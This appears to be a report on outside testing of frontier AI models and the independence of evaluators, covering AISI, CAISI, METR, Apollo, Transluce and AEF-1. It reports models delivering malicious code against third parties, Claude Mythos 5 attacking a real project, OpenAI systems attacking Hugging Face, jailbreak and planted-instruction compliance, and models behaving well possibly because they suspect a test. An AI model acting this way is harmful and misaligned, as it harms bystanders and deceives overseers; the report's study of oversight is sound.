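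They then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would attack uninvolved third parties. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
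| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is hard to interpret because, in 89 per cent of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated.

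Anthropic and AISI disagreed most about the newer Claude models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of its replays, and suggested that better alignment training may have helped. AISI saw a similar drop but also found that the newer models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of its runs. If the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test, they might not do so in real use.

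AISI's caution seems right on this evidence. Anthropic could do more to settle the question, because it knows how it trained each model. Järviniemi and colleagues say they lack the training information they would need to explain the result confidently. AISI could run the model without filters, read its reasoning and publish an embarrassing result, but Anthropic holds the records that might explain it.

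AISI's test wasn't wholly independent of Anthropic either. It ran on the institute's own version of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic originally released, and Claude Opus 5 acted as the auditor in every scenario. This didn't obviously favour Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 had the worst result. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for a third review, which could catch mistakes that AISI missed.

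### American tests of Chinese models

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the standards laboratory that organised the speech-recognition tests of the 1980s. US developers have given CAISI early access to models under voluntary agreements, but it doesn't need permission to test the many Chinese models that anyone can download.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It used 19 benchmarks to compare them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also calculated that GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

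The models differed more on security. When testers used a common method of getting round safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

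CAISI had no financial stake in DeepSeek's failure, but the US government had a political one. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump had told CAISI to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but it means an American official chose which country's propaganda to look for. A fairer test would also have asked all the models about misleading American narratives.

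Outsiders can check much of the work on capabilities, because DeepSeek's models and several of the benchmarks are public. In mid-2025, METR used its own tasks and found that DeepSeek's best models were about as capable of working alone as leading models from late 2024. This supports CAISI's finding that DeepSeek was behind, but METR's test didn't cover costs, security or propaganda. The propaganda result would be the hardest to replicate convincingly, since someone has to decide which narratives are misleading. The models in CAISI's comparison are also long out of date, so its figures are of little use for judging the Chinese models that companies are adopting in late 2026.

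### What the law requires in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can demand access to the model through the developer's servers or by other technical means, and this can include access to source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

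The EU AI Act gives regulators the power to test models but does not require them to test every one. It requires developers of the most capable models to carry out evaluations, so the developer can still hold the test, run the model and score the answers. The Act also generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which is when METR and AISI would most like to see the model.

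The EU's Code of Practice goes further on outside evaluators. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to test their models for systemic risks and to have qualified, independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the outside test only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty in their risk assessment.

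Signatories to the Code also agree that, after releasing a model, they will give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. OpenAI gave METR much the same access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by agreement with METR rather than under the Code. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to demonstrate internal and external validity, meaning that the result is sound and would carry over to real conditions.

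American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can meet that last requirement by saying so. Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

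New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state's law gives a public body the Commission's power to demand a model and test it.

### Who ran the joint tests

Governments without much computing power or access could in principle share the work. The International Network, which Britain, the US, the EU, Singapore, Kenya and five others formed in November 2024, has published three joint tests. Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in all three and found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models.

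Adan and colleagues also distinguish writing tasks or supplying translations from setting the rules, such as what counts as harm, how to analyse the results and which automatic scorer to use. Kenya moved up from annotating data in an earlier test to writing tasks for the 2025 test of AI agents, but there is no evidence either way on whether it could have repeated the 2025 test alone.

The EU's AI Office had nearly the opposite role. Adan and colleagues use it as their example of an institute that ran tests other people had designed. This gave the AI Office practice in running models, which it will need if it uses the Commission's new powers. But it would also have to choose or write its own tests and defend the scoring to a company facing a fine.

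Working together could also help institutes avoid repeating AISI's mistakes of July 2026. The network's 2026 guide to automated testing is of limited use for this because it doesn't cover tests of AI agents. It refers readers to other guidance on configuring a sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions inside the test.

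## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, Britain's institute could read the model's reasoning but lacked the training records that might have explained it. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its systems, records and staff, and so could in principle consult those training records.

METR had already warned that a test just before release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a model could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor while staff are using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as how it responds when a model misbehaves, which a test of the model can't reveal. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked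 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that embedding can combine deeper access with stronger security controls. If private reasoning and unreleased models stay on the developer's machines, attackers like those who probed METR's systems in May have one fewer place to look for them.

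### METR's pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents working inside a company might deliberately cause harm there. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. According to METR (2026), the most unusual access was at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent weeks testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

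METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could use publicly, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a digest that quotes METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted, but readers have to take METR's word for that.

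### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic chooses the evidence and writes the argument, and METR judges whether it is sound.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it knew what Anthropic was leaving out. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent a revised version partway through the review, and METR published a review of each version so readers could see the differences.

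A METR review in May was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in February that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field, based partly on an internal survey about how people used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and earlier METR research had found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it.

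METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons that weren't in Anthropic's report. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR had run its own tests on the model, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. That is a serious criticism, because a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't have months of public use to draw on.

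The report drew heavily on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests of research ability. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence.

Anthropic's August report shows why an outsider should read the private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed a factor of two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have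 been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger project to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. As in its pre-release tests, METR took no payment beyond free access to the models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

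The data included figures on several stages of training and the computing power each used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic ran its own models and recorded the scores, and METR analysed them.

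METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
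| Range under other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in this figure. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choices about how to analyse the scores. One of those choices is how to account for the difficulty of the tasks. If a model goes from solving 80 per cent of a test to solving 90 per cent, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the last tasks are than the rest. Different assumptions about this give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well.

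The earlier period matters just as much, since the estimate is a ratio. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If the earlier period was unusually slow, and a normal year would have brought 13.5 points, the real speed-up is 1.4 times rather than 1.9. METR listed an unusually slow earlier period among the ways it could be wrong. It also gave two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

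The unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could argue that the pace jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and was otherwise unchanged. The newer internal models make that explanation much harder to believe. Outsiders could not have learned this by testing released models.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, a view held by most but not all of the team. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the qualifier "well-specified". How far the gains extend to messier work is unknown.

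It is even harder to tell how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up was due to AI. If the causes add up and the pace has doubled, AI would have added 0.8 of the old pace and everything else 0.2. On the 1.4 estimate, AI would have added about 0.3. METR called the 80 per cent figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

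In informal polls described by Brinsa, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model let them do their jobs about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the staff are right, a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for the computers to run it, so the company's models wouldn't improve 12 times as fast.

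### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and did so extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

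Readers can still examine how METR used the index and chose its models, and judge whether "about twice" fairly summarizes estimates that run from 1.1 to 2.9. They can't rerun the unreleased models or tell how far the hidden evidence should move them from the public estimate. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The forecast is the hardest part of the report to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding of no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the report's most important statement for policymakers, and it depends on details that Anthropic removed.

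Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them because the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up. This argument is reasonable, because if rapid progress is the danger, publishing instructions for it would make things worse. But the best evidence about why a company is speeding up will nearly always be useful to its competitors, so the same argument could justify hiding most of what any future assessment finds.

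Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of having the report at all, but wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. Legislators could then get a second opinion from their own experts without publishing the details for other developers to read.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a broader objection in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for evaluators to "verify" or "audit" much, because there are no settled methods and companies rarely make claims precise enough to test. An accountant can inspect private books and issue a short opinion because other accountants would apply the same rules. METR had no such rules, and its own team didn't fully agree, so it matters more that others can see the evidence.

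Anthropic also changed the scope of the work midway through. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached any conclusion. METR reported this, and also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### The pledges of September 2026

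While METR was at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that each leading company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who would verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to taking this step immediately, without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September.

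Gyges (2026) quotes Amodei's proposal in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* but rejects the comparison with banks, because a bank supervisor has the authority of the state, while Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. A bank could not cancel part of a supervisor's inspection halfway through, as Anthropic did with the compute check.

Within a week of Altman's pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter on how embedding should work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to meet five conditions:

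- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control (their personal and financial ties are a dispute of their own).
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions for a short list of reasons, and to speak freely to the company's board.
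- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, through lawsuits or by cutting off funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Anthropic could defend its redactions under the letter's exception for intellectual property, but its right to remove any non-public information is much broader than the letter allows.

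Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as a weaker promise than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company can work with an outside evaluator without letting it work inside the company.

In the same update, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. By then the study of Anthropic's research speed had only two weeks left, so the study is a poor guide to how the new arrangement will work.

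### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI first set out what it wanted from assessors in a document of 22 September by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The document centres on the "safety case", a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would examine whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff kept to its conditions. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

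On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research has the largest assignment with published terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

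This follows a design Apollo Research had proposed in September. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. This gives evaluators a clear target, but claims that something never happened are much easier to disprove than to prove. One clear case of subversion would refute the third claim. Finding none would mean less, because OpenAI is giving Apollo selected models and checkpoints, and the behaviour that OpenAI's own systems have already flagged. An attempt that those systems missed could be outside that material.

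METR has more freedom to choose its questions, within a narrow area. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts). OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its priorities and designs its experiments within the agreed access. It can sample checkpoints and records of what the model did, and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed.

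Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model, will help monitor and debug training. It plans to publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but it isn't designed to inform the public about their safety.

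The table compares the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are clearest with METR's study of Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | 4 months | 6 weeks, from early December |
| Question | How much AI speeds up research | Whether models subvert their controls | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests work |
| Access | Internal data and interviews, without use of unreleased models | Selected models, checkpoints and training data, and approved staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and records |
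| What the company can keep out | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | That redactions occurred and whether they mattered | How redactions and refused attestations affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions mattered |

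None of the three arrangements is continuous, whereas GovAI recommends continuous evaluation with a detailed report at least every quarter. OpenAI's terms allow hands-on testing of unreleased models, which METR's study of Anthropic didn't include. Apollo is also explicitly protected against redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI could still remove confidential evidence behind such a finding, but Apollo can then explain how the gap affects its conclusions.

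An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

This rule may make a statement more reliable than an anonymous remark, because an attestation commits OpenAI itself, while an employee may be mistaken or may be describing a plan that the company has since abandoned. But employees are most useful to an evaluator when they disagree with the company. The researcher who told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind Anthropic's speed-up was giving a personal opinion, and Anthropic had no official view to attest to. Under Apollo's terms, METR might have had to leave that opinion out.

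### Does this count as employee-level access?

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the team's access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and decides whether to grant any further access the team requests. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the open letter two months earlier.

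Critics have focused on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could deter employees who have something to report, because OpenAI would know they had contacted the team.

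Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, said that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees and aren't "hired to do a specific job". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to quietly walk back.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for assessing key safety claims.

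A limited pilot is a sensible way to start, particularly for small organisations that have to protect what they see. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027. Limited access may be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether OpenAI's tests for deception detect it. It is much less suited to finding problems that nobody at OpenAI has thought to ask about, and finding those was a large part of the case for embedding evaluators.

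The critics are clearly right about the promise. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention what Altman had said in September. The agreements may well fulfil the Accord. Mowshowitz still welcomes them because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them and the assessors are credible.

### Access and evidence

The title of a September 2026 article from the think tank Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, sums up a different worry. Even complete access would tell the public little if evaluators couldn't publish what they found.

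METR's work at Anthropic partly bears this out. METR saw a great deal, but the public received a conclusion, a table of what was missing and the weaker part of the argument. METR had more reason than anyone to defend the result, yet it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". But without METR's access, outsiders would not know that Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend, or that the company was less confident in private than in public that its research had not yet doubled in speed.

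Transluce's agreement with OpenAI leaves a wider gap between what evaluators can test and what they can publish. Transluce's staff can test at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but they can't publish any results about internal-only models. Their complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where they can also take disputes. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its users, the committee would learn of it and could press OpenAI to act. But Transluce couldn't publish the finding, so outsiders would have no way to tell whether anyone had acted.

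## The AEF-1 standard and the dispute over evaluators' independence

In the open letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum asked AI companies to rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent" and cited its own standard, AEF-1, as an example of the terms it wanted. The Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for outside tests of AI systems and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in.

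Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that its staff contributed to the standard. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, says it co-developed the standard. These groups know which conditions developers tend to refuse, but they also had to decide how strict to be about ties that some of their own staff have.

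### What AEF-1 asks of an evaluator

Under its policy for meeting the AEF-1 standard, SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training. It tells readers which versions it got and whether that was enough.

Its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, states that SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. Readers can therefore see that the testers had only eight days and that blocked requests didn't lower the scores. GPT-5.5 beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's knowledge tests.

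Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The standard allows payment. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test, but never accepts money that depends on the result. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts that bear on a particular evaluation. If Epoch AI had followed such a disclosure rule in 2024, it would have had to name OpenAI as the funder of FrontierMath at launch.

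Under SecureBio's version of the rules, the evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its report. The developer sees a draft and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but it can't remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

SecureBio adds its own rules about custody of the test set. It keeps a held-out set of questions that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on those questions with their scores on the rest. It gives developers only overall scores, so they can't tell which tasks their model failed and train for them. It also publishes its own report alongside the developer's, which makes it harder for the developer to quote only a flattering line.

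### METR's checklist for its Anthropic study

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". METR answered "No" for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was still accurate, because the question covers only current employment.

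The table compares the standard's main conditions with what is known about the study. The "No" entry is METR's recorded answer, and the other entries summarise METR's account of the work.

| Condition | METR's study of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Enough access | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews, without use of unreleased models |
| No control by the developer | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models |
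| No staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor | "No", with one evaluator in job talks |
| Evaluator decides what to analyse | METR controlled its analysis, but Anthropic dropped one planned question |
| Evaluator discloses redactions | METR listed important evidence that it could not discuss |

METR could reasonably say that it met all of these conditions. But a reader who saw only the ticked boxes would not learn about the job talks or the dropped question, or that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. METR disclosed all of this in its report, and the report's disclosure section is Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks. The checklist is therefore useful mainly for prompting the explanations that go with it.

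### How evaluators pay their bills

Four of the best-known evaluators have made different choices about money from developers.

| Evaluator | Fees from developers it tests | Other money or help |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Donations, government support and free use of models |
| Apollo Research | Market rate, as a general rule | No other grants or investments from those companies |
| SecureBio | Costs, in some cases | Discloses funding in each public report |
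| Transluce | Allowed, but none by November 2026 | 38 per cent of 2025 revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic employees |

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as they are in established industries. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and OpenAI says its payments to testers never depend on it. These policies rule out the crudest kind of influence, but a company can still hire a different evaluator next time, so an evaluator's income over several years can depend on its results.

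METR avoids that problem by relying on donations. Its website lists donors including foundations such as Pew and Packard, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But it uses a large amount of free computing from those companies, which is worth a lot of money; $600,000 worth was stolen in March.

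Government support can create conflicts too. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office and lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders. The institute was partly responsible for the July incident with Claude Mythos 5, so METR will be judging a funder's work when it reviews that incident. AEF-1's rule on control wouldn't cover this conflict, because the institute didn't develop the model, but the general duty to disclose conflicts should.

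Transluce's funding rules differ from METR's. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money was given as unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. The policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so any money from former employees with valuable shares would be additional to the 38 per cent.

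Transluce is now assessing OpenAI's safety tests, after receiving about five times as much money from staff at OpenAI's main rival as from staff at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that the donors asked for anything in return, and Transluce deserves credit for publishing the numbers. Its policy also requires it to disclose such funding with the results of each evaluation. Even so, Transluce could lose a third of its income if a few hundred people at one company stopped donating, which gives it a reason to worry about what they think of it.

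Some evaluators also sell other products or services. Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients as one part of a much larger business. The September letter says embedded evaluators should have no other "significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, but doesn't say how much is significant.

### Past jobs and job offers

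In late November, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped the ties among AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Five days later, he examined AEF-1.

Bak-Coleman illustrates AEF-1's gaps with an invented example. A man leaves the AI company he started with his sister, gives her his shares, and sets up an evaluator with money from a charity run by their father, who has invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and accepts. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

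AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, and an honest evaluator would surely mention the job offer under that rule. But the general rule works only if people recognise their own conflicts, and a checklist exists because people often fail to do so.

Bak-Coleman's strongest point is about recent employment. AEF-1's question covers only people who work for a developer during the evaluation. One researcher left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's May 2026 report on risks at four companies, including OpenAI. Bak-Coleman says that report's checklist doesn't mention the researcher's former job at OpenAI. In another case, a consultant advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered GPT-4o. OpenAI lists the consultant as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card.

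The journal PNAS treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. An evaluator could adopt the same rule by adding one line to a form. The rule wouldn't have to exclude anybody, and it would cover both of Bak-Coleman's examples if the jobs fell within those 48 months.

Job talks are a more serious conflict than past jobs, since the evaluator stands to gain from the company's goodwill while the evaluation is under way. METR's disclosure let readers take this into account, but they can't tell how much the talks affected the evaluation. The American accountants' professional code is stricter and requires an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to come off that client's audit. This would be hard for a team as small as METR's, but the person in talks could presumably work on a different company's evaluation in the meantime.

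### Competitors as owners and as testers

AEF-1 forbids a company from controlling an evaluator that tests its system, but does not cover control by the company's rivals. As Bak-Coleman points out, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse, without breaking that rule. The evaluator would still have to disclose any shares the rival held.

A milder version of this may already exist. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire one of its four embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

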